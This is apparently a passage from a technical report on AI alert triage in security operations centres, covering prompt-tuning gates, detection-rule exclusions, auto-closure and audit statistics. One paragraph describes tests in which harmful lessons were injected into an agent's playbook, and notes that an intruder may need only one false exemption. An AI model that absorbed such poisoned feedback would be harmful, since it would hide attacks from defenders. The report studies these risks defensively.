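The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GEPA, which sought accuracy here but can work with other scores. *REFINE* argues that a penalty for missed threats wouldn't work, because one edit can make recall jump and no penalty of the right size exists. For the final choice of version, at least, such a penalty is easy to find. Suppose the score is:

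accuracy − *λ* × (1 − recall)

With eight threats, each miss lowers the score by *λ*/8. If *λ* is above 8, one miss lowers the score more than any gain in accuracy could raise it, so the highest-scoring version is the one the gate would select, provided any version passes. The search might still go differently, because a heavy penalty could make it discard versions that are one edit away from being good. *REFINE* doesn't report a GEPA run with such a penalty, which would have shown whether this happens.

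Another weakness is that the gate uses the same 100 alerts from which the model wrote the instructions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the prompt that scores best on a set of examples may merely suit those examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 12 of 17 automatically edited prompts did better on the examples used for tuning, but three of those 12 did worse on new ones.

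GEPA's separate validation set reduces this risk. A SOC could likewise reserve some past alerts for the gate, but with only eight known threats, each one reserved would leave the model one fewer to learn from.

### What a recall of 1.0 establishes

Even the perfect scores on later alerts rest on few threats. If an agent's true recall is *r*, its chance of catching *n* independent threats in a row is *r*ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *r* at which that chance drops to 5%:

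| Alert type | Later threats, all caught | True recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 96% |
| Credential theft | 19 | 85% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 55% |

The three runs used the same alerts, so they don't add to these numbers. The gate is weaker still for credential theft. Even if the model had never seen the eight past threats while writing the instructions, catching all of them would be compatible with a true recall of 69%.

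These limits also assume the labels are right. The labels are the analysts' everyday dispositions, so an agent that escalates everything the analysts escalated has a recall of 1.0, even if it misses attacks that they also missed. In the field study by Moosmann and colleagues, two of the six cases were true alarms, and four of the analysts' 23 verdicts on them were "false alarm". An agent that copied those verdicts would score a recall of 1.0 against the dispositions while escalating only 19 of the 23, or 83%. The cases were hand-picked, so the 83% is only an illustration.

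REFINE would then teach the agent the analysts' mistake. If an analyst has closed an attack as harmless and the agent escalates it, the program counts the escalation as an error to fix. The prompt states that similar alerts with different dispositions often differ in some hidden way, and instructs the rewriting model to find the difference and write it down as a condition. This is good advice when the analysts had a reason, but if one of them made a mistake, the model may invent a reason and apply it to later alerts.

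*REFINE* treats inconsistent dispositions as differences in operational judgement rather than as errors. But whether an intruder is using a stolen password is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the company's preferences.

The method also assumes that nobody manipulates the alerts or labels, so a SOC would need to protect it against contaminated feedback, as it would a retrained model. ACE withstood some random harm in tests by Zhang and colleagues. When they added harmful lessons at every fifth step, its accuracy at tagging financial documents fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. With harmful lessons at every step, it fell to 66.7%, below the 70.7% of the model without a playbook. But average accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to deliberate attacks, because an intruder may need only one false exemption.

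Renewal is meant to keep REFINE's instructions current as conditions change, but *REFINE* reports no test of it. Each renewal replaces the old alerts with recent ones, which makes sense because alerts about a malicious address may no longer need an analyst once the SOC has blocked it. But a rare attack may be missing from the recent alerts, and the new instructions can then drop the advice that used to catch it and still pass the gate. A SOC could prevent this by adding to the gate a small set of verified attacks that stays in place across renewals, and removing an attack only when an engineer confirms that it no longer matters.

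### Long rule lists and short documents

ACE's playbooks grew to between 18,000 and 58,000 tokens in the company's test, while REFINE's documents had between 4,100 and 7,600. The longest playbook is roughly the length of a short novel, and few engineers would read it through after every update. That undermines the main advantage of written instructions over a retrained model, which is that people can read them.

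Such growth is common. *SkillZip* (2026) found that automatically improved instructions grew to about 5.2 times their original length after five rounds, as repeated rules and ever narrower exceptions piled up. Each addition may have been reasonable when the program made it.

It is less clear whether length also harms detection. *REFINE* links ACE's weaker results on later alerts to the rules ACE had accumulated, but Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed instructions. When they limited ACE's playbook to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens, accuracy on the financial task stayed between 78.3% and 78.6%, which suggests that the extra length did little harm or good there. The company's test can't settle the disagreement, because REFINE and ACE differ in much more than the length of their instructions.

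Shortening instructions can also remove local facts, which are the main thing analysts have to teach an agent. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote instructions without any feedback on the results. After 30 rounds, 84.2% of the items that a model would have written anyway remained, but only 23.1% of the items it would not have written. In a SOC, the second group would include facts such as students' habit of opening tunnels from their own laptops.

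Feedback should protect many of those facts, since removing a useful one causes errors that the next test can detect. But the test can't detect the loss of a fact that matters only for alerts it doesn't include. An engineer reviewing an update should therefore read the deleted lines as carefully as the new ones, which is practical with a 5,000-token document.

### Faulty investigations behind correct verdicts

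The rewriting model can learn from a disposition whether the agent's verdict was right, but not whether the agent investigated properly. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed recorded logs through a working SIEM and had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. They organised the agent's work in five common ways, from a few quick searches to repeated self-checking. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, though newer models may do better.

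The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One common type of agent, which uses each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned records and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour.

Across the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 dismissals of harmless alerts and 211 dismissals of attacks. Analysts giving feedback on verdicts would therefore have approved this bad habit 82% of the time. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, they would approve it close to 100% of the time.

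REFINE's rewriting model receives the agent's reasoning, so it might identify cases where the agent missed a threat because a search returned nothing. But the prompt also instructs the model to find the reasoning behind correct verdicts and reinforce it. If the agent has closed dozens of harmless alerts after empty searches, the model could easily turn that shortcut into an explicit rule.

Asking the agent to check its own verdicts introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. Agents also searched no more before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing an alert may mean that nobody looks at it again.

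Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that closes an alert only after finding positive evidence of a harmless explanation or completing a sufficiently thorough investigation. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides or orders more searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

Most of that gain probably came from the investigating agent's instructions and a log that clearly marked empty searches as empty, rather than from the debate. In the main test, the deciding agent correctly overturned 31 proposed verdicts, but all of them were false alarms rather than missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system. The test covered a narrow range of attacks. Two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 alerts, and AIDA missed all three alerts from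 another kind of scan.

A SOC can write AIDA's rule about empty searches into an agent's instructions before it sees a need for the rule in analysts' dispositions. To keep later revisions from removing the rule, the SOC could have analysts grade a sample of the agent's investigations as well as its verdicts, noting any missing searches or unsupported conclusions. GEPA can use these written comments, though someone should first check them against the logs.

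## Exclusions that silence detection rules

When a written rule keeps raising useless alerts, the usual lasting correction is an exclusion. An engineer adds a condition under which the rule no longer fires:

```
Before:  alert if A
After:   alert if A, unless B
```

Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy into their own systems, has many such exclusions. One of its rules raises an alert when an important scheduled task is deleted from a Windows computer (A). Upgrades to the built-in virus scanner delete and re-add its tasks, so each upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions made by the computer's own account (B) and wrote the reason next to the new line.

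Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, call this fix sound and proportionate. The rule still covers deletions by people. But it now excludes everything that meets both conditions, harmless or not, and neither the rule nor its revision history contains guidance on when to reconsider the exclusion.

### Why excluding is often the right choice

Suppose a rule raises 200 alerts a day and a backup program causes 190 of them. At three minutes each, those 190 take up 9.5 hours of analysts' time every day. If one in 100,000 of them came from an attack, analysts who read them all would see one about every 17 months and might well overlook it. Excluding the backup program would leave analysts ten alerts a day to read properly.

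The alternatives to an exclusion are usually worse. The person who maintains the rule can rarely remove the backup program. Writing a more precise rule takes time and testing, and may be impossible if nothing in the logs distinguishes the harmless activity from the malicious. Lowering the alert's severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule means losing everything it detects.

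A few exclusions can also save a lot of work, because a few rules cause most of the noise. *Ruling the Rules*, a study of network detection rules at a security provider, found that 0.5% of the rules produced more than 80% of the alerts and incidents. But the noisiest rules also led to most of the investigations, so exclusions for them need care.

SOCs that use a supplier's rules have another reason to prefer exclusions to direct edits, which the supplier's next update may overwrite. Elastic's *Tuning prebuilt detection rules*, an older product guide, recommends exceptions because they survive such updates. But this also means that an exception can outlast several versions of the rule it was written for.

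### Nine years of Sigma rules

Companies rarely publish their own detection rules, because the rules reveal what the companies can and can't detect. Sigma's complete revision history is public, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could follow exclusions from the day a maintainer added them. They examined 8,234 revisions, made over nine years, that changed what a rule matched. A program with fixed criteria compared each version with the next and counted an added exclusion only if the revision didn't also broaden what the rule searched for.

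Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The ratio alone is weak evidence, because an exclusion has to be added before it can be removed. How long each exclusion lasts is more informative.

To answer it, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used survival analysis, which estimates how long things last when many of them haven't ended yet, by counting each surviving case as having lasted at least as long as the observation so far. They could measure the duration of 1,584 exclusions:

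| Time since the exclusion was added | Share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

Maintainers add exclusions to established rules as well as new ones. The median rule was 492 days old when it received an exclusion. In 503 of the 1,642 cases, the maintainer only added an entry to an existing list of exceptions, an edit of about one line that a reviewer can easily approve without much scrutiny.

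One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies of files. Backup software does this all the time, but ransomware also does it shortly before encrypting a disk. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule, and 24 are still in force. The other three were removed only because someone rewrote them in a slightly different form. In October 2022 the rule gained temporary exclusions for whole folders of installed software, with a comment telling users to replace them with the exact applications they run. These exclusions were still there three and a half years later, and any organisation that copies the rule without reading the comment inherits them.

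### Whether important exclusions get more attention

Maintainers might reasonably leave most exclusions alone and concentrate on those that affect the only rule for an attack technique. Sigma rules are labeled with the techniques they detect, and 84 of the 329 techniques have only one rule. Ideally, maintainers would review exclusions on these rules sooner, because no other Sigma rule covers the technique.

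Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign of this. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only one for a technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. If exclusions in both groups were equally likely to remain in force, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.49).

They conclude that persistence does not depend on how much other detection exists, but the smaller group in the comparison had only eight withdrawals, too few to support so strong a claim. By a rough calculation, the true withdrawal rate in that group could be from 0.4 to 1.7 times the rate elsewhere. Maintainers are therefore unlikely to be reviewing these exclusions several times as fast as others, but they could be reviewing them somewhat faster. The rule writers also assigned the labels themselves, and at least one label names the wrong technique.

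### How far to trust the counts

One of the researchers checked the program by labelling 120 revisions by hand. He couldn't decide on 27 of them, which shows how hard it is to tell a narrowed rule from a rewritten one without knowing where it runs. Of the 58 flagged revisions he could decide on, he agreed with the program on 48, or 83%. If that share holds for all 1,642 revisions the program flagged, about 1,360 of them added exclusions without widening the rule. This estimate leaves out any the program missed. No one else labelled the sample, and he had discussed 15 of the 120 revisions with an AI assistant.

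The maintainers' notes, which neither the program nor the rater saw, independently support the program's classifications. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in the notes for 31% of the added exclusions that could be matched to a single note, compared with 3% for revisions that neither added nor withdrew an exclusion.

Some errors bias the result against the study's conclusion by overcounting withdrawn exclusions. When a maintainer replaces two narrow exclusions with a single broad one, the program counts a withdrawal, even though the rule now excludes more. It also counts an exclusion as gone if a different exclusion on the same rule disappears. The true share of exclusions still in force after three years is therefore probably a little above 86.7%.

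The larger limit is that the study measures the text of rules in a public collection. Sigma's maintainers write for thousands of unknown networks and can't find out whether anyone still uses a given backup program. A SOC can check this on its own network, so it might withdraw exclusions more often. It might also withdraw them less often, since fewer people can see its rules. The study observed no live detection and no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the exclusions have hidden, if any.

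### Why an exclusion escapes review

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions can go unreviewed because people review a rule when it fires. An analyst sees the alert, decides whether it was useful and may ask for a change. An exclusion stops the rule from firing on one kind of event, which removes the alert that would have prompted someone to review the exclusion. The rule still fires on other events, so it appears to be working.

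In some products, an exclusion stops detection altogether. *How do SIEM exclusions work?* (ar3diu, 2025), a question on a Google user forum, asked whether an exclusion does this or only hides the alert. According to documentation quoted in the accepted answer, the rule doesn't evaluate excluded events at all. If that rule was the only source of alerts about those events, AI further down the line never receives them, and no analyst's disposition can correct a mistaken exclusion.

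Interviews with rule developers fit this account. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or revise network detection rules. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by its false positives, but only three mentioned missed attacks. At one company, developers tried out new rules on the networks of several large customers, and if a rule raised no alerts there, they took that as a sign that it was well written. This is a sensible way to avoid floods of alerts, but a rule that could never detect anything would also pass. Vermeer and colleagues found that feedback from alerts to rules was limited, often came only after a flood of false alarms, and barely existed for missed attacks.

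The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Exclusions may also last because they are still right. If a company runs the same backup program for ten years, its exclusion for that program should last as long. The timing of withdrawals fits both explanations. About half came within six months and three quarters within a year, which could happen if people forgot about exclusions, or if they withdrew the bad ones early and kept the good ones. A SOC could test this by taking a random sample of its old exclusions and checking how many still match a legitimate program that somebody uses.

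Removing an exclusion is also harder than adding one. The person adding it can see the noisy alerts, but anyone removing it later has to find out why it exists, whether the reason still holds and whether the noise will come back. Usually nobody has that job. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes the same problem outside security, at a large cloud company where engineers often treated rules for detecting system faults as valid indefinitely because the company had no process for refining them.

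AI may widen the gap by making exclusions even easier to add. Microsoft Sentinel uses machine learning to recommend what to exclude from a rule, and shows which accounts, machines and other items appear most often in the rule's alerts. This helps users find noise. A similar list of exclusions that are no longer needed would be at least as useful, and the same data could probably support one.

### Exclusions that rest on details an attacker can choose

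How much an exclusion weakens detection depends partly on whether an intruder could meet its condition. Some conditions involve parts of a computer that only an administrator can change, while others rely on details that any program can set for itself.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran sorted 5,336 excluded file locations and names in this way. About 64% relied on details that a program without special privileges could choose, and 33% required privileged access. The 64% figure doesn't mean that those exclusions are mistakes or that anyone has exploited them. Many cover a single program and save a lot of work. But a SOC that accepts less detection in exchange for fewer alerts should know which kind of exclusion it is accepting, and the revision history usually doesn't record this.

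Defenders can often choose a better condition for an exclusion. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Components of a Robust Detection* advises them to filter out harmless activity using details that are hard for an adversary to manipulate. In one Sigma revision, a maintainer replaced five loose exclusions with three precise ones, apparently without being asked.

### Whether rules get narrower overall

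The results of an earlier study of the same collection seem to differ. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules in Sigma and in a similar collection from the software company Splunk. The detection logic of about 56% changed at least once. The language model GPT-5 then classified each change by purpose. In Sigma, 41% of the changes widened a rule's coverage, 30% reduced false positives, 12% did both, and the rest were unclear.

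Maintainers widened rules more often than they narrowed them, but they also kept adding exclusions and rarely removed any. A rule can detect more attacks and have more exclusions at the same time. For example, one Sigma rule detects system programs running under false names. Each program added to its list needs an exclusion for the genuine copy, so the two lists grow together and the rule loses little coverage.

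*The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that among 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended "net-narrower" and 37 "net-wider", a ratio of 13 to 1. The count covers only revisions that added or withdrew exclusions, and leaves out those that widened a rule in other ways. It is good evidence that exclusions accumulate, but much weaker evidence that the rules as a whole detect less than they used to.

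Long and Evans also reported that when maintainers reversed a change to a Sigma rule's structure, they typically did so within 114.5 hours, or about five days. This figure covers only changes that the very next revision undid, so it leaves out an exclusion that has stood since 2021 and can't show how quickly bad edits get fixed in general. The survival analysis includes these longer-lasting changes.

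Long and Evans's figures on timing support the idea that noise drives narrowing. The median time between one Sigma revision that reduced false positives and the next was 32 days when no widening came in between, compared with 125 days between successive widening revisions. Maintainers learn of false alarms quickly, but a gap in coverage may stay unknown until somebody studies a new attack. However, a language model inferred the purposes of the revisions from the rule text, and Long and Evans checked its readings mostly for consistency rather than against what the maintainers had intended.

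### Owners, expiry dates and replayed attacks

The simplest remedy is to give every exclusion an owner, a reason and an expiry date, as in the correction record for the tunnel alerts. The owner should probably be a role rather than a person, since exclusions often stay in place after people change jobs. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 rule developers, and six wanted better documentation of rules, including earlier changes.

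An expiry date is the most direct fix for the missing signal. When the exclusion expires, the rule fires again if the activity is still going on, and somebody has to decide again whether to exclude it. In Microsoft Sentinel, exceptions that an analyst creates from an incident expire after 24 hours by default. The analyst can choose a later time or write the exception into the rule itself, where it presumably stays until somebody edits it.

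Short expiry dates on exclusions create work. A SOC with 400 exclusions that each last 90 days would face about 1,600 renewals a year, or 270 hours of work at ten minutes each. Analysts would soon renew them without reviewing them. A one-year limit would reduce the work to about 67 hours, and the SOC could keep the 90-day limit for the riskiest exclusions. It could also count how often each exclusion matches, without raising alerts. If an exclusion hasn't matched anything for months, the SOC can remove it with almost no increase in false alerts.

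Before accepting an exclusion, an engineer should replay recorded attacks through the old and new versions of the rule. If the old version catches an attack and the new one doesn't, the exclusion is too broad. This takes little time once the SOC has the recordings, but passing is limited evidence that the exclusion is safe. In *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), 60 people, mostly students, wrote network rules and tested them on sample traffic, but they had trouble writing rules that also worked on hidden samples. An exclusion can likewise pass on the recorded attacks and still hide others, so the recordings need as much variety as the test set for a retrained model. The SOC can supplement them with planted test attacks.

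The engineer also needs to confirm that the replay ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automatic check on a detection pipeline that reported a pass after 48 seconds, although neither of its two false-alarm tests had run. One of the data stores the tests needed wasn't set up, and the program counted only failures, which tests that never ran couldn't produce. A replay that counted only missed attacks would have the same flaw, so it should fail unless every expected test returns a result.

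Most SOCs will already have a backlog of exclusions without owners or dates. Lecomte, a consultant who leads a SOC team, advises organisations to decide who reviews exclusions and how often. WithSecure tells its customers to look for exclusions that are too broad, overlap with others or are no longer needed.

Reviewers can start with exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to match, which made up 657 of the 5,336 file locations and names (12%) in the Sigma data. Within this group, it makes sense to begin with exclusions in rules that are the SOC's only detection for a technique. Another 984 were narrow and required privileged access, so reviewers could leave them until last. Reviewers can't tell from this order which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on what runs on the network. A broad exclusion may be correct if the company uses the software everywhere, and a narrow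 one may have been a mistake from the start.

After removing a bad exclusion, the SOC should check what it missed, just as it should after rolling back a model. To do this, it should run the corrected rule over its stored logs, going back to when the exclusion was added or as far as the logs allow.

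## Alerts that no person reviews

A rule may raise an alert that no person sees. In auto-closure, an AI closes the alert without analyst review, as in Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent and the system that Turcotte and colleagues built for Sophos. Unlike an excluded event, a closed alert leaves a record that somebody can check later.

### Selective labels

An analyst can correct the AI's mistake when it flags a harmless alert, but if it closes an alert about a real attack, no analyst sees the alert and nobody records a correction. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases receive a verdict.

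The problem is common outside security. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients selected for further testing.

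*Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2006) describes a program that learned from an analyst's verdicts and could discard alerts it classified as false with high confidence. Pietraszek pointed out that if the program began to classify every alert as false, it would discard them all. No analyst would then see them, so none would become training examples and the program would never recover. His remedy was to send the analyst a random fraction of the alerts the program would otherwise discard.

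### How the figures improve while detection gets worse

Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a month, of which 100 come from attacks, and its AI becomes stricter between January and June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent to analysts | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Attacks among them | 90 | 70 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Alerts closed by the AI | 90,000 | 95,000 |
| Attacks among them | 10 | 30 |
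| Recall | 90% | 70% |

The number of missed attacks has tripled, but the SOC can observe only the first four rows, which show half as many alerts to review and better precision. If it counts every unchallenged closure as correct, it will also calculate that accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%.

In this example, the share of closures that are right, or negative predictive value, falls only from 99.99% to 99.97%. The security company Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its triage product. Whatever the company means by the phrase, readers can learn little about missed attacks from such a figure unless they also know the recall.

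Retraining can carry these errors into the next model. If the SOC labels the 30 closed attacks "harmless", the next model learns to close similar ones. If the SOC leaves all automatically closed alerts out of the training data, the model learns nothing about them, and the remaining data misrepresent the alert stream. Sophos leaves them out. In one six-month dataset, analysts had investigated 13% of all alerts, but 34% of those that remained after Sophos removed the automatic closures.

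Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail with selective labels. One obstacle is that no weight can make up for a kind of alert that analysts never see. The estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore require that every kind of case had some chance of receiving a label, and that whoever chose the cases did not rely on relevant information missing from the records.

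Automatic closure of alerts needs checking after launch, even if it was tested carefully beforehand. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) describe a triage model at CrowdStrike. They set its threshold for automatic closure so that 98% of the alerts it would close were harmless. In the following week's data, only 90.8% were harmless, so the share of wrong closures rose from 2% to about 9%. Khanna and colleagues report this drop and call for continued monitoring. CrowdStrike's blog post, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, gives the 98% target alongside results from the later week but omits the 90.8%.

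### What a random audit can detect

The most direct check is to have analysts review a random sample of closed alerts. Let *p* be the share of closed alerts that are really attacks. The chance that *n* randomly chosen alerts include no attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Attacks among closed alerts | Reviews needed | Time at ten minutes each |
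|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The last row represents nearly three years of work for one person. Review times vary widely. Most triage at Sophos takes 1 to 16 minutes, while Khanna and colleagues put a review at about an hour.

In the invented SOC, about 1 in 3,200 of the alerts closed in June was a missed attack. Auditors would have to review about 9,500 closed alerts, a tenth of the month's total, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 30 missed attacks.

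By the same rule, an audit that finds no missed attacks proves little. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if none of *n* patients has had a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the SOC reviews 1,000 of June's closures and finds no attack, as many as 0.3% of all the closures could still be missed attacks. That would be 285 missed attacks, nearly three times the number of attacks in the whole month.

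Auditors also overlook attacks. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), tier 2 analysts typically catch 85–90% of real threats under time pressure. If auditors recognise a share *d* of the attacks they review, the SOC needs about 3 ÷ (*p* × *d*) reviews, which raises the number from 30,000 to 33,000–35,000. If they can see the AI's verdict and catch only 54% of its wrongly cleared attacks, as in Bono's trial, the number rises to about 56,000. Hiding the verdict is therefore one of the easiest ways to improve an audit. But a larger sample won't reveal a kind of attack that auditors always mistake for harmless activity.

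A random sample of closed alerts is more likely to include one from an attack that set off many alerts. If an AI had closed all 1,101 alerts from the supercomputing centre's database break-in, a 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. It would have only a 5% chance of including one of the five alerts from the same intruder's earlier scans.

### Estimating the total from uneven samples

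SOCs often review some groups of closed alerts more heavily than others. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, they need to divide the number found in each group by the share of that group they reviewed, then add the results:

estimated misses = Σ (misses found in the group ÷ share of the group reviewed)

For example:

| Group of closed alerts | Closed | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
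|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain or high-impact | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 6 | 6 ÷ 0.50 = 12 |
| Routine | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 1 | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,980 | 7 | 112 |

Without the weights, a manager might apply the sample's overall miss rate, 7 in 1,980, to all 100,000 alerts and estimate 354 misses. Most of the misses in the weighted estimate are in the routine group, but the manager might also conclude that the uncertain group is the main problem because it produced six of the seven misses in the sample.

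The estimate of 112 is still very rough, because 100 of it comes from a single alert that the auditors happened to pick. A 95% interval for the routine group runs from about 3 to 560. If the auditors had not picked that alert, the total estimate would have been 12, although there could still plausibly have been up to 300 routine misses. A SOC should therefore report the range along with the estimate.

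Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that its system would otherwise close. Each category of alert gets an equal share of the sample so that common categories don't crowd out rare ones. The system's reported false-negative rate of 1.36% is based on this sample. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they weighted the result to reflect how common each category is, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

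Sophos reports that in all but two cases, the event behind a missed alert also set off other alerts that the system handled correctly. Missing an alert therefore often doesn't mean missing the attack. In the two exceptions, the system had learned its mistake from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. These results cover only the misses that Sophos found.

### Other ways to find missed attacks

| Method | What it misses | Main cost |
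|---|---|---|
| Review more of the uncertain or high-impact cases | Attacks that the AI confidently closes as routine | Analysts' time on difficult alerts |
| Plant test attacks | Techniques that nobody thought to test | Building tests and keeping them current |
| Run a second detector | Attacks that both detectors misjudge | Another system, and more false alarms |
| Trace confirmed incidents back to closed alerts | Attacks that nobody discovers | Long delays and log storage |
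| Always send a small random share to analysts | Most rare attacks, because the sample is small | Steady work on mostly harmless alerts |

Uncertain cases are a sensible place to look first. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a system that must escalate any alert about which its model is highly uncertain. But checking only uncertain cases would have missed every wrong closure in the CrowdStrike test, because the system made them all with high confidence. High-impact cases, such as alerts about administrators' accounts, also deserve extra review, however confident the AI is, because a mistake there does more harm.

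For each hour of work, planting attacks gives far more information about recall than randomly auditing closed alerts, which would take thousands of reviews to find a handful of attacks. If the planted activity starts with real events on a test machine, it also tests the detection rules and can reveal an exclusion that has silenced one, which the audit can't do.

Planted attacks need their own label. In *ADR* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks involving companies' AI agents, 17% of the alerts that analysts reviewed were correct detections of non-malicious activity, mostly from the company's own security testers. If analysts close such alerts as "benign" and the SOC retrains on that verdict, the AI learns to ignore the techniques the testers were imitating. The SOC should count planted attacks when it measures recall but keep them out of the everyday labels.

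A second detector can catch many of the first one's mistakes. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the five agent designs between them escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), while the best single design escalated 60%. But all five missed the other 26. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have missed no more than about 17. They used the same language model and searched the same logs, so some shared mistakes are unsurprising. Two commercial products may have the same weakness if both rely on the same company's model.

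Combining them also produced false alarms. At least one design escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%. At that rate, a SOC with 50,000 alerts a day would get about 7,000 false alarms, so analysts could review only a sample of the disagreements. A less demanding option is to assign each alert randomly to one of two detectors. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a case left unlabelled under one decision-maker might have been labelled under another. Random assignment helps only where the detectors make different choices.

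Tracing incidents back to earlier alerts uses real attacks and takes few resources. Once investigators confirm a break-in, they list every earlier alert about the same machines and accounts, check which ones the AI closed, and correct the labels on those. But the results come late. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM report in which organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. By then, the SOC may have replaced the AI several times or deleted the logs. The method also over-represents noisy attacks, since quiet ones are less likely to be confirmed.

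Reviewing a small random sample of the alerts that the AI would close is a poor way to find rare attacks, but it is the only one of these methods that gives every such alert a known chance of review. The sample should include alerts from categories that everyone considers safe. The SOC should send the sampled alerts to the ordinary queue before the AI closes them, so that analysts can respond to an attack at once, and mix them with flagged alerts as in a blind review.

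A SOC with limited time would do best to keep this random share small and constant, run planted attacks regularly and trace back every confirmed incident. It can use any remaining hours to review high-impact closures. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days after introducing automation are especially important for reviewing its decisions. Extra review makes sense then, but the random share should continue afterwards, because CrowdStrike's model got worse from one period to the next without anyone changing it.

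### The baseline before AI

Supporters of auto-closure can fairly reply that people never reviewed all the alerts. In a contributed article in The Hacker News, Prophet Security argues that teams used to sample alerts because they lacked the staff, whereas an AI can investigate every one.

Surveys support the first half of this argument, although companies that sell AI triage or related products paid for them:

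- Prophet Security's survey of 250 professionals, covered in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), found that teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Of the respondents, 60% said that such an alert had later become a serious incident.
- A survey of 649 practitioners for the vendor Crogl, covered in BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026), found that teams investigated only 37% of daily alerts.
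- Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

The surveys disagree about the size of the gap, but a large one is plausible. According to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a summary of Fuchs's paper, spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts.

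Full human review would also miss some attacks. In a model from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), the share of attacks detected falls from 97.1% to 88.5% when analysts review all alerts instead of 12% of them. The drop is almost entirely due to the assumption that analysts recognise 90% of attacks, because reviewing every alert lets them dismiss any attack the system has flagged. But false alarms also fall, from 12.6% to 0.7%.

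A fair comparison of detection with and without AI holds the analysts' time constant. Suppose 10,000 alerts a day include 10 attacks, and analysts have time to review 37% of the alerts and recognise 90% of the attacks they see. If they choose alerts at random, they catch about 3.3 attacks a day. If an AI with a recall of 80% chooses the same number or fewer for them, they catch 7.2. The AI improves detection whenever its recall is above 37%, which even a mediocre detector may achieve. In practice it needs a higher recall than that, because analysts have always looked at the most severe alerts first.

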